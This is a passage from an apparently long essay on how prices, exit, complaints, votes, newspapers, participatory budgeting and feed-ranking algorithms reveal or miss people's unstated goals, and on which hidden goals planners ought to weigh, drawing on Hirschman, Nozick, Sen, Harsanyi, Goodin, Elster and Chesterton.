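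Prices also leave out harm to people who are neither buying nor selling, like the neighbours of a smoky brickworks. Hayek accepted this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that smoke, noise and deforestation need some substitute for the price mechanism.

A more serious limit is that people with no money can't affect prices. The economist Amartya Sen argued that in the Bengal famine of 1943 there was not much less food than usual, but the price of rice had risen far faster than rural wages. Hungry labourers could not pay for the rice, so traders had no reason to bring it to them. Historians still dispute how large the shortage was, but few doubt that wages fell far behind prices.

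### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman used "exit" for leaving an organisation that is getting worse and "voice" for trying to change it. A school that loses 15 pupils knows its numbers have fallen, but the cause could be the teaching, the bus or a fall in births ten years earlier. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* says a firm learns of its customers' departures through "a set of statistics" (quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*). People who complain can explain what is wrong.

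Hirschman worried that exit can silence voice. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts his puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The angriest customers, businesses with cargo to ship, would have complained the loudest, but they had quickly switched to trucks. Because the government owned and subsidised the railways, the managers didn't much mind losing the revenue. Hirschman expected something similar in public schools if the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private ones.

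Suppose 20 of a school's 300 families regularly write to the head and attend meetings. If 15 of those 20 leave, the school loses 5 percent of its families and 75 percent of its critics, and the head may well believe that things have improved. Hirschman also saw this pattern in the arguments of black activists in the United States, who said that integration which lifted out a few promising individuals weakened the group they left behind.

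Leaving works better when the organisation needs its customers' money and some of them are slow to leave. If all the customers left a bad restaurant in the same week, it would close before the owner could replace the cook.

Complaints carry the most information of these signals, but somebody has to interpret them. Jacobs's *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* describes an East Harlem project whose tenants hated a rectangular lawn. A social worker was surprised by how often they brought it up. One tenant explained that the builders had torn down their houses and scattered their friends, and that they had nowhere nearby to get a cup of coffee or a newspaper, while important visitors admired the grass and said, "Now the poor have everything!" A housing office that sorted complaints by subject would have recorded this one as being about the lawn and missed the loss of homes, friends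 and shops.

Complaining takes time and can be risky. A tenant who depends on the housing office for repairs has good reason not to complain about it. Managers can also ignore a complaint more easily than a loss of income, so people who complain often need another threat, such as leaving, voting or publicity.

### Choosing a community

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick applies the idea of leaving to whole societies. He asks readers to imagine that they can create any world they like, with any inhabitants. The inhabitants can also create worlds and move to them. A world lasts only if none of its members would rather live in another world that would also last.

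Nobody can rule such a world as a tyrant, because the subjects would leave. Anyone in it would also be unable to take much more than they contribute, because the others would do better without them.

Nozick thought no single community could be best for everybody, and he supported this with a long list of people, from Wittgenstein to Elizabeth Taylor. His real-world version of utopia is therefore a framework in which people can freely set up, join and leave communities. One community could be strictly religious and another share all its property. The state would only protect people from force and fraud and enforce agreements, including the right to leave.

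His reason is that someone with a complete account of what people need could design a society from it, but anyone else does better with a filter, trying many arrangements and discarding those that people reject. This applies directly to hidden goals, since a family that moves away because the evenings are lonely doesn't need to know that loneliness is the reason.

Nozick lists several ways the real world differs from his model. Communities affect their neighbours, people must spend time and money finding out about the alternatives, and some communities may keep their members ignorant or stop them from leaving. He also says somebody must make sure children learn what other ways of life exist, but he doesn't explain how.

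Leaving is a poor way to report the loss of anything tied to a place. People who move to a better-run town can take their savings, but they have to leave their relatives and their grocer behind. Someone who stays in a badly run town to be near an elderly mother looks the same in the population figures as a satisfied resident. If that person does leave, the mother loses something too, although she had no part in the decision.

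Communities can also refuse to admit people. Nozick's framework gives everyone a right to leave but no right to be let in anywhere, and a town that bans small houses can keep poor families out without mentioning them. The people with the most reason to leave a bad community may therefore have the fewest places to go.

### Votes and newspapers

Governments have to respond to voters who can vote them out, but a vote contains very little information. If voters care about thirty yes-or-no issues, there are more than a billion (2³⁰) possible combinations of answers, but a ballot with two candidates offers only two choices.

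Newspapers can make votes more useful by telling people what their government has done. The best-known test of this is Besley and Burgess's *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002). In their model, some politicians always help the victims of a disaster and some never do. The rest help if it will get them re-elected, so they need voters to hear about it. The model predicts more help where more people read newspapers, more people vote and elections are more closely contested.

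Besley and Burgess tested this on India's sixteen largest states from 1958 to 1992, measuring how much grain each state's public system distributed and how much the state spent on disaster relief. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for events that affected the whole country in a given year.

A 10 percent fall in food production was associated with a 1 percent rise in public food distribution in states with middling newspaper circulation, and a 2.28 percent rise in states at the 75th percentile. States with higher circulation also spent more on relief after floods damaged crops. Richer states did not respond better than poorer ones.

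Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the link. Hindi and English papers made no detectable difference to how states responded, probably because they covered local events less and poor villagers could not read them. This makes it harder to argue that newspaper circulation is only a proxy for education or general progress, which should have raised the circulation of all three kinds.

Besley and Burgess tried to rule out other explanations by predicting each state's newspaper circulation from who owned its newspapers. Newspapers owned by political parties tended to sell less. With this method, the link between circulation and relief got stronger. But the method works only if ownership affects relief through circulation alone, and states where parties own many newspapers may differ in other ways, such as how their politicians treat critics.

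The study also shows the limits of this channel. States distributed about 15 percent more food in election years and the years before them, so hungry people did better if the harvest failed in one of those years. After controlling for state and year, Besley and Burgess found no relationship between a state's poverty rate and either its food distribution or its disaster relief. Indian governments were responding to shocks rather than to people who were poor every year.

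Sen and the economist Jean Drèze saw the same contrast on a larger scale. India has had no major famine since independence in 1947. China, which had neither a free press nor competitive elections, had a famine between 1958 and 1961 that killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people. But Drèze and Sen also calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths every eight years or so outnumbered those in the Chinese famine. The press usually doesn't report a child's death after years of poor food as it would a famine.

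### Asking for sewers

Citizens can tell a government what they want in more detail if they help write its budget. In the late 1980s several Brazilian cities began letting them do this, and Porto Alegre became the model. Each year, residents met in neighbourhood assemblies to list the investments they wanted and elect delegates. A council of elected residents then worked with the mayor's staff to rank the demands, giving extra weight to poor areas and to those that most lacked the service in question. Delegates checked whether the city carried out the work.

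Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, followed 3,651 areas of Brazil from 1990 to 2004. By 2004, 169 municipalities with about 27 percent of the population were using participatory budgeting. Municipalities that adopted it raised the share of their budget spent on health and sanitation by 2 to 3 percentage points more than the others, without spending more overall. Their infant mortality also fell by an extra 1 to 2 deaths per 1,000 infants. The national rate fell from 48 to 33 in roughly the same period, so most of the improvement had other causes.

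At Porto Alegre's assemblies, residents asked for housing, paved streets and basic sanitation. Infant mortality was not among the priorities they voted on. If Gonçalves is right, their complaints about sewage still helped to save children's lives, which suggests that voting or complaining can sometimes serve a goal that people haven't named.

The main doubt about the comparison is that mayors chose whether to adopt the system, and the places that did were already wealthier, more urban and better educated. Many of the mayors belonged to the left-wing Workers' Party and might have built sewers anyway. Gonçalves ran several checks for this and the pattern held. Another research team, writing for Good Authority, estimated that infant mortality fell by almost 20 percent in municipalities that had used the system for more than eight years. That effect is much larger, but the cities that kept the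 system that long were probably the ones where it was working.

Even in the best years, only a little over 20,000 of Porto Alegre's roughly 1.2 million residents took part in the assemblies, less than 2 percent. Participants were poorer than the average resident and more often women or retired, but the councillors they elected were usually better educated or better off than average. Residents may also have preferred projects that they could easily check, as Gonçalves points out, such as a paved street rather than kinder treatment at a clinic.

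Participatory budgeting also depended on the mayor, who could ignore the plan or abandon it. It has almost disappeared from Brazil, according to *Political effects on the discontinuation of participatory budgeting in municipalities*, although there are nearly 12,000 such programmes in 71 countries. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* attributes the decline to laws that gave mayors less freedom over spending. Residents had little reason to attend meetings once the mayor had little money left to allocate.

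### Does every interest have a watchdog?

Lindblom thought that a democracy could cope with officials who ignore important values, because almost every interest has a watchdog, a group or agency that will protest when a policy threatens that interest. An official who forgets about small savers will soon hear from the savings banks. *Assessing incrementalism* quotes him as saying that this mutual adjustment can often give "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any one person's attempt to consider everything.

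Jacobs was a watchdog of this kind. In 1961 New York proposed to clear part of her own neighbourhood, the West Village, for urban renewal. She led the residents who opposed the plan, and the city dropped it. But most of the neighbourhoods New York cleared had nobody like Jacobs, a journalist with a talent for publicity who had just written a book about city planning.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why many large interests go undefended. Suppose a rule would gain ten firms 40,000 dollars each and cost 100,000 people 5 dollars each. The firms would gain 400,000 dollars and the public would lose 500,000, for a net loss of 100,000. But each firm has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while few people would spend an evening at a hearing to save 5 dollars. Scattered interests sometimes find a defender, as consumers did in the 1960s, but they need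 somebody willing to work for reasons other than personal gain.

Lindblom later became less confident in his argument. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he argued that business has a privileged position in democracies, because governments need firms to invest and so listen to them without much prompting. Groups can organise only around interests they have noticed, so Lindblom's argument works best for goals that one official forgot but somebody else remembers.

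### When the platform chooses the signal

Whoever runs a feedback channel has to decide what counts as a signal. Social media companies get far more feedback than any housing office, since their users react to posts all day. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. This ranking treated engagement as a sign that people wanted to see more of the same.

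Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested that assumption on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

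The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary.

| Rating | Algorithm's choice compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

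People were slightly happier overall with the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so a company that looked only at time spent would have seen an improvement.

Asking users what they wanted had drawbacks too. The researchers built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Few people want to read an opponent's tweet at a given moment, though many might want to live in a country where people read their opponents' views. A variant that used hostility to break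 ties between equally rated tweets sharply reduced attacks without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated single tweets on one occasion. An earlier experiment that changed Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for up to three months found no significant effect on their feelings about the other party. So the study shows that what users engage with differs from what they say they want, but not that this difference has lasting effects.

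A later study suggests why they differ. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their personal values in autumn 2024, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts the users followed. These posts tended to match the users' own values (average correlation 0.30), while the posts that X's algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

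Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply to argue. In Hirschman's terms, users were exercising voice, which the platform recorded as demand. This explanation still needs an experiment, since the data on users' own behaviour came from only 149 people.

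### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson has proposed a system of government called futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected politicians would define a written measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP adjusted for leisure, nature and international respect. Speculators would decide, by betting, which laws would raise it.

In Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), Hanson explains how markets could decide which bills become law. The government issues an asset that pays more when measured welfare is higher. For each bill, people trade this asset in two markets. The first cancels and refunds all its trades if the bill fails, and the second does so if it passes. If the price is 104 in the first market and 101 in the second, traders expect the bill to help, so it becomes law. A trader who thinks welfare would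 reach 108 under the bill can buy at 104, and will gain 4 if the bill passes and the forecast is right.

This could draw out a lot of dispersed knowledge, as Hayek's prices do, because people can profit from what they know. But they profit only from knowledge that helps them forecast the measure. Suppose a government measured the welfare of the imaginary housing estate by the condition and number of its flats. A bill to move from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) would raise the measure from 10 to 12 but lower the residents' total from 20 to 19.48. Traders who forecast perfectly would pass the bill, and someone who knew how much residents would miss their street could not profit from that knowledge.

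Hanson's first answer is that bad measures are a familiar problem. Politicians might slip a favourite road into the welfare formula, but they already put favourite roads into bills, so he thinks the worst case is no worse than the present. Voters could insist on general measures and punish politicians who abuse them. His second answer is to start small, for example by asking a betting market whether a project will meet its deadline, and to fix any problems before trying the scheme on a country. In his fuller scheme, speculators can also block a policy they expect to look bad under a later definition of welfare.

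That last safeguard helps with goals that people notice within a few years. The claim about the worst case is less convincing. Today's laws are vague and officials apply them loosely, which leaves room for goals that nobody has written down. Hanson makes a similar point, saying futarchy's biggest weakness is that it makes hypocrisy harder. Many people want laws against gambling and prostitution but don't want the police to enforce them strictly. If voters made reducing prostitution part of the welfare formula, they would get harsh enforcement and might turn against the whole system. Hanson sees this as an obstacle to adopting futarchy, but it also shows how a precise measure can destroy an informal compromise that was serving people's hidden goals.

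He mentions in passing a measure that would not need a list of goals. If people could buy and sell citizenship, its price would reflect everything that makes a country attractive, including things nobody can name. But it would mostly reflect the wishes of people rich enough to buy and willing to move. A change that ruined life for people who would never sell might not affect the price at all.

### Steering by several criteria

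The social theorist Aaron Benanav objects to steering an economy by any single number. In *Beyond Capitalism*, a two-part essay in the New Left Review (2025), he argues that capitalist firms have to put profitability first, so they consider other goals, such as satisfying work, free time and a healthy environment, only as far as profit allows. He wants an economy that pursues several goals without converting them into a common score. Households and firms would use different kinds of money, so that firms could not accumulate profits for their owners. Democratic boards would direct investment by comparing plans that do well on different criteria.

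Suppose a board has to choose between a bakery plan that makes cheaper bread and one that uses less energy and has no night shift. No formula settles this, so the members have to argue and vote. They are somewhat like Lindblom's official, who weighed better homes against a delay without first ranking his goals. Arguing before the vote also lets members object to something that isn't on any list, such as the loss of the only café that opens at five in the morning.

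Critics can object that somebody still picks the criteria. A board that compares plans on cost, energy and working conditions will see figures for only those three, and specialists will have designed the plans to do well on them. For the café to be considered, a board member has to know about it and be willing to hold up the meeting to raise it. Supporters can reply that a market also applies a criterion, and that people can at least argue about the board's criteria in public and change them.

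That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show which system would cover more goals. Boards take up people's evenings, so they will hear most from those with free time, while buyers can reject a bad loaf in seconds without giving a reason. Nobody has yet run a whole economy in the way Benanav describes, so we would still have to discover its faults, whereas we already know those of markets well.

### Who cannot send a signal

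Feedback covers more goals than a plan when the people affected notice a loss soon enough to trace its cause, can report it easily while it is still reversible, and can penalise whoever ignores them. Buying a bad sofa meets all of these conditions. The loss of East Harlem's street life met only the first. Tenants felt the loss, but they had nobody they could pay to restore what was gone and few other flats to move to, and their official complaint was about grass.

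Planners can do better than feedback when people can't feel the harm. A family that ate badly soaked manioc could not have reported the cyanide through a price or a vote, but a chemist could have found it.

Several channels work better than one, as long as they don't all leave out the same people. Relief in India reached people who could not have bought food, because newspapers and votes work for people with little money. But prices, exit, complaints and lobbying all favour people with money, education or spare time, so adding lobbying to a market may only give the same people a second way to report their goals.

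Unlike poor adults, children can't vote. They also have little money and can't leave home, so they depend on adults who want the same things they do. Brazilian infants benefited because their parents also wanted drains. The parents of Chinese girls with bound feet knew about the pain but had a reason to ignore it.

Prisoners, care home residents and tenants with nowhere else to go can complain, but often only to the people they are complaining about. Since they can't leave, the manager's figures will look the same however badly things are going. An inspector who visits unannounced and talks to them in private can partly make up for this.

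Future people can't use any of these channels. Markets give them some protection, because a landowner who ruins the soil will get less for the land if buyers expect poor harvests. But this protection weakens quickly as the harm moves further into the future. A spruce crop can take 80 years to mature, and at 5 percent interest, a loss of 100,000 dollars 80 years from now lowers the value of a forest today by only about 2,000 dollars.

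Some governments therefore appoint people to speak for those who can't. Norway created an ombudsman for children in 1981, and Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. The Welsh commissioner can't ask future people what they want, so the law that created the post lists seven goals.

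## Which hidden goals deserve weight

Planners can learn from a vote, a complaint or a family moving away that their list of objectives left something out, but not whether they ought to add it. A tenant who complains about her building may miss the corner shop, or she may object to the poorer families the council has housed next door. Some people's unstated goals are to have status over others or to keep others out, and a plan may be better if it ignores those goals.

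Schooling is a good test case because parents want several things from it. Suppose a town sends the children of 900 old-town families to one secondary school and the children of 100 families from a newer estate to another. The council wants to merge the schools to improve exam results and save money. Many old-town parents oppose the merger because they like their children to attend the better school in town, which requires other people's children to attend the worse one, but they don't give this reason.

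### Counting every preference alike

The simplest rule is to weight every preference by its strength, whatever it is for. Utilitarians, who judge a policy by the total well-being it produces, have often defended this rule. According to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism repels us only because sadists invariably do harm. The rule appeals to people worried about top-down design because officials allowed to decide which wishes are respectable will probably favour their own.

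But the rule gives odd results. If each old-town family values its superior school at 1 point and each estate family loses 8 points from being shut out, the rule favours separate schools by 900 points to 800. If only 700 families lived in the old town, it would favour the merger by 800 to 700. Few people would think the estate children's claim depends on how many neighbours look down on them.

Another utilitarian, R. M. Hare, answered objections like this by saying that critics rely on unrealistic cases. He thought it obvious that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that the wish outweighed their suffering. Chang replies that the desire can be mild if enough people share it, and that prejudice could easily change the outcome of ordinary decisions about immigration or segregation.

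The legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell defend the rule differently. They suggest that a policy that goes against people's current preferences may change those preferences and so raise welfare in the long run. For example, old-town children might make friends on the estate within a year. That could well happen, but Chang objects that the wrongness of persecuting a minority should not depend on whether the majority can learn to like it.

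### Leaving out malice

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, also thought that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for that person. But he counted only true preferences, which people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were calm enough to choose well. He distinguished these from manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour.

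This step would remove some of the opposition to the merger. A parent who opposes it for fear that estate children will lower everyone's marks is relying on a factual belief. If that belief is false, the council can disregard the preference without insulting the parent.

Harsanyi also excluded some true preferences, namely "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that utilitarians help other people out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. He wrote that someone with malicious wishes still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality".

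In the town, Harsanyi's list excludes the goals of parents who despise the estate. It does not clearly exclude those of an ambitious mother who wishes the estate children well but wants her son ahead of them in the queue for jobs. Her son can only move up if somebody else moves down. Most status-seeking is like this, so the list misses much of it.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would count only personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and not external preferences, which are about what other people should get. In his example, a white applicant may favour a law school that excludes black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one.

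Ronald Dworkin called counting external preferences double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out looks more like undercounting the people who hold them. Chang thinks the charge of double counting does not settle the matter, because it assumes that external preferences should not count. He would exclude them for a different reason. Utilitarianism appeals to us because it treats everybody with equal concern, and counting preferences that deny some people equal concern would make it self-undermining.

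The reasoning that excludes snobbery also excludes partial kindness. A grandmother in Bethnal Green who wanted her own grandchildren well fed, and gave no thought to anybody else's, had an external preference. Harsanyi at first counted such preferences, but later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should leave them out. A planner who followed that advice would have to ignore part of what families lost when they moved to the Essex estate, which is a serious drawback of excluding snobbery this way.

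### Filtering through public argument

Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, calls the removal of objectionable wishes "laundering preferences". Rights protect people from such wishes by acting as output filters, which block certain decisions whatever the majority wants. Input filters instead keep the wishes out of the calculation. Goodin prefers input filters because a government that weighs how much the majority despises a minority has already insulted the minority, even if a right later prevents it from acting on the result.

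He looks for reasons to launder that come from people's own preferences. Several apply to the town:

- Parents may be misinformed, so that their choices don't reflect what they really want.
- They may wish they were less snobbish, in which case the council can side with the preference they would rather have.
- They may gain from a pact in which each family gives up its wish to outrank the others, provided the others do the same.

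The pact suits the desire for status particularly well. If all 1,000 families each pay for 100 hours of private tutoring to move their children up the class ranking, and the tutoring helps every child equally, they buy 100,000 hours and the ranking stays the same. Goodin notes that people who realised this might agree to rule out such wishes from the start.

Goodin also argues that collective decisions make people launder their own preferences, since some arguments that work in private cannot be put to a public meeting. Thai villagers told anthropologists how they intended to vote on public works, but after the village had discussed the matter they often voted differently, with more regard for the community. Goodin adds that one vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little to gain by voting selfishly and may as well vote for what they think is right.

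Old-town parents who want the council to keep the estate children out are unlikely to say so in a public meeting. Several may instead talk about standards, traditions and the length of the walk. Public argument has then made their stated reasons more acceptable without changing what they want. Goodin concedes something similar about his proposal that legislatures should forbid members to insult groups of citizens. Members could still pass a racist bill, and the rule would be little more than a polite fiction, though he thinks the politeness matters to the people it protects.

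The filter also excludes harmless goals, such as the childcare that parents don't like to mention at public meetings. An anonymous questionnaire would reveal that need, but also the contempt for the estate. A council therefore can't rely on one procedure both to uncover hidden goals and to judge them.

### Wants that grew up under deprivation

These three positions deal with people who want too much at others' expense, whereas *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the philosopher Jon Elster, considers people who want too little. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they were sour. People often adjust their wishes to what they can get without noticing, and philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences.

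Amartya Sen discussed a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 percent of widowers but only 2.5 percent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so they were probably not that much healthier. Sen thought they had learned to expect little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable clean water. They did not think their conditions were unhealthy until a government programme gave them a basis for comparison.

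In the town, estate families who have never known anyone at the better school may say in a survey that their own is fine. If they report a loss of 2 points instead of 8, the separate schools win by 900 to 200. The rule that counts all preferences alike would then reward the old-town families both for wanting to be on top and for having taught the estate families not to mind.

Planners can misuse distrust of contented people, though. An official who wants to clear a neighbourhood can say that its residents like it only because they know nothing better. Elster's version partly guards against this. If people could have had something else and still prefer what they have, their preference cannot simply be the result of having no choice. The council could therefore offer estate children places at the old-town school, with the bus fare paid, and see how many take them.

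Nussbaum relies instead on a list of central capabilities that every society should secure for its members, including health, education and the ability to live with and for others. The list protects widows who don't complain. But like any list, it may leave something out, and Nussbaum accepts that people should keep revising it.

### Motives that deserve nothing but still matter

Suppose the council decides that the wish for a superior school deserves no weight and merges the schools. Old-town parents can still move to the next town or pay for private schooling. Hanson's claim that reforms built only on stated motives tend to fail applies whether or not the hidden motives are admirable. For example, when courts ordered American school districts to desegregate in the 1970s, many white families left the cities for the suburbs. White families had already been leaving, and researchers still dispute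 how many more left because of the court orders.

A planner doesn't have to respect such a motive but does have to allow for its effects. The council should exclude the old-town parents' snobbery when it works out what the merger is worth, but include it when it predicts who will enrol.

The prediction may lead the council to change its plan. It could agree with neighbouring towns to merge schools at the same time, so that families gain nothing by moving. It could also follow Merton's advice to replace what it abolishes, and find a harmless outlet for the same ambition, such as a school orchestra that families can boast about without any other school being worse.

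A planner who allows for a motive can end up giving in to it. If the council abandons the merger whenever enough parents threaten to leave, it has counted their preference after all, and has given the most weight to parents who can afford to go. The council can guard against this by looking for the cheapest way to deal with the threat before considering whether to abandon the merger.

### A defence of anything at all?

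Critics of utopian plans can also abuse the idea of hidden goals by using it to defend bad customs and institutions. Any custom or institution, however bad, probably benefits somebody, so a defender who may appeal to benefits nobody has noticed can never lose the argument. Three well-known discussions of conservatism help show how far such appeals can go.

Chesterton (1929), in *The Thing*, imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and to come back when he can explain what the fence is for. Then, he says, "I may allow you to destroy it."

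Chesterton's story of the fence asks reformers to find out why a fence was put up, then lets them remove it, although people often quote the story in defence of keeping fences. If a farmer put the fence up to keep his neighbours off land they had always shared, finding this out shows reformers why it should come down.

Read strictly, the rule would also keep useless fences standing forever, because nobody can see a use that doesn't exist. It would be better to ask reformers how the fence got there and what would happen without it, though sometimes they can't be expected to know. Nobody in the Amazon could have explained which step in preparing manioc removed the cyanide. Where people cannot work out a custom's use by thinking about it, they may learn more by suspending it in one place for a while. Waiting can also cause harm, as it did to the young girls whose feet were bound while footbinding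 continued.

Hirschman's lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which grew into his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), identified three standard arguments against reform. The perversity argument claims that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect, the futility argument that it will change nothing fundamental, and the jeopardy argument that it will endanger something valuable that people have already won. He thought that opponents of reform choose these arguments partly because they would rather not attack a popular aim directly. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) points out that both left and right use these arguments.

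Warnings about hidden goals fit Hirschman's scheme uncomfortably well. The claim that a new estate will destroy street life is a jeopardy argument, and Merton's prediction that the ward boss will come back is close to a futility argument. Hirschman argued that people make such claims by habit, which is a reason to ask for evidence in each case. Most local accounts of a 1936 Colombian land reform called it perverse, because landowners had supposedly reacted by evicting their tenants. Hirschman examined the record and concluded that these accounts were unfair and that the law had achieved several useful things.

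Hirschman's best example for planners is the English Poor Law. Critics of the old system, which topped up low wages with public money, said that it made the poor idle. In 1834 Parliament tried to prevent this with a law that offered help mainly in workhouses, which separated families and made inmates wear special clothes. Hirschman writes that the law's opponents soon showed there were worse evils than the promotion of idleness, among them the loss of community and common decency. Parliament had designed the law around one unintended effect of the old system and neglected these other harms.

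But a familiar argument can still be correct. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur, but thought they were much rarer than people claim. More often, a side effect cancels only part of the gain. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to cause more deaths than they prevent. He also thought that governments tend to spot and correct perverse effects because they make policy repeatedly and in small steps. This reassurance applies much less when a government moves five million people in three years.

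The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, made the strongest claim of the three. He defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, as they might value a grandmother, and a better substitute does not make up for its loss in either case. He also suggested that people have to accept some things as given.

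Cohen was a lifelong socialist, and the bias he argues for protects only what is valuable, so it doesn't help anyone defend privilege. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as not absolute. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes Cohen declining to say how far we should honour it when it conflicts with other truths.

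The size of the bias can determine which plans a person accepts. The imaginary housing estate began with a total of 16 points, and a plan that named three of its four goals ended at 17.32. Someone who gave the existing neighbourhood a 2-point bonus simply for being there would reject that plan but accept the best possible estate, which scored 20. With a 5-point bonus, they would reject every plan.

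Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains the bias in a way that makes its size easier to judge. People become attached to things in their lives, including some of fairly neutral value, and severing those attachments hurts. If that is the whole explanation, a planner has to ask who is attached and how strongly. There would be a strong case for keeping a street where people have lived for fifty years, but very little case for keeping an empty office block that nobody remembers. The pain of severing an attachment counts against a change but does not always outweigh the reasons for it. Members of an exclusive club, for example, may be attached to its exclusionary rules.

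### Four questions for a claimed hidden goal

Anyone who says that a plan will damage a hidden goal should be able to answer four questions.

1. Can you name the goal, in words specific enough that somebody could check whether people still have it after the change?
2. Who would lose it, and who pays for it now?
3. Would the people who have it endorse it once somebody stated it, with the facts in front of them and the people who pay for it in the room?
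4. Could something else supply it at a reasonable cost?

The third question is based on ideas from Harsanyi and Goodin. Elster's warning applies to the answer, since people who have never had an alternative may endorse almost anything. A claim that fails the first question may still be true, as in the manioc example. Such a claim justifies a small, reversible trial but not a veto.

In 1929 the Soviet government introduced a continuous working week so that factories could run every day. Officials divided workers into five groups, each with its own rest day. On paper, workers also gained leisure, with one day off in five instead of one in seven. But shared days off became less common. If groups were assigned at random, two people had a one in five chance of having the same day off, and four friends had a one in 125 chance of all resting together.

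The goal, time off with family and friends, is easy to name. Almost every worker stood to lose it, and the only drawback of keeping it was that machines stood idle. Workers said openly that they wanted it, although complaining was risky. The sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, in *The Seven Day Circle* (1985), recounts a complaint to the newspaper *Pravda* that a holiday was no holiday if you had to spend it alone.

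The remaining question is whether anything could substitute for a common day of rest. Officials could put a husband and wife in the same group, but a person's relatives, friends and football team don't divide neatly into five groups. In 1931 the government began moving to a six-day week in which most people rested together. The four answers support keeping a common day of rest, though any day would do. Churchgoers had a further claim to Sunday itself, but the government knew about that goal and was deliberately attacking it.

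The same questions lead to a different answer for legacy admissions, in which many American universities favour applicants whose parents studied there. Defenders name two goals, the loyalty of former students and the donations it brings. They less often mention a third, the wish of successful families to pass their position on to their children.

Former students and their children would lose if legacy admissions were abolished, but other applicants lose under the current practice, because each place that goes to a legacy applicant is one that someone else doesn't get. Parents can defend loyalty as a goal in public. It is much harder for them to tell a better-qualified stranger that a place should go to a family that has already had one. Some parents would say it anyway, so willingness to endorse a goal publicly isn't enough to justify giving it weight, and who gains and loses must also count.

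Universities can get loyalty and money without legacy preferences. Johns Hopkins University had stopped favouring legacy applicants by 2014, and their share of its first-year students fell from 12.5 percent in 2009 to 3.5 percent in 2019. In 2018 a former student, Michael Bloomberg, gave it 1.8 billion dollars for financial aid. His gift is weak evidence about ordinary donors, but Coffman, O'Neil and Starr (2010) compared giving at about a hundred leading American universities and, after allowing for alumni wealth, found no significant evidence that legacy preferences increased it. No other policy can meet the third goal, because the families want the advantage itself, and they can have it only if other people's children do not.
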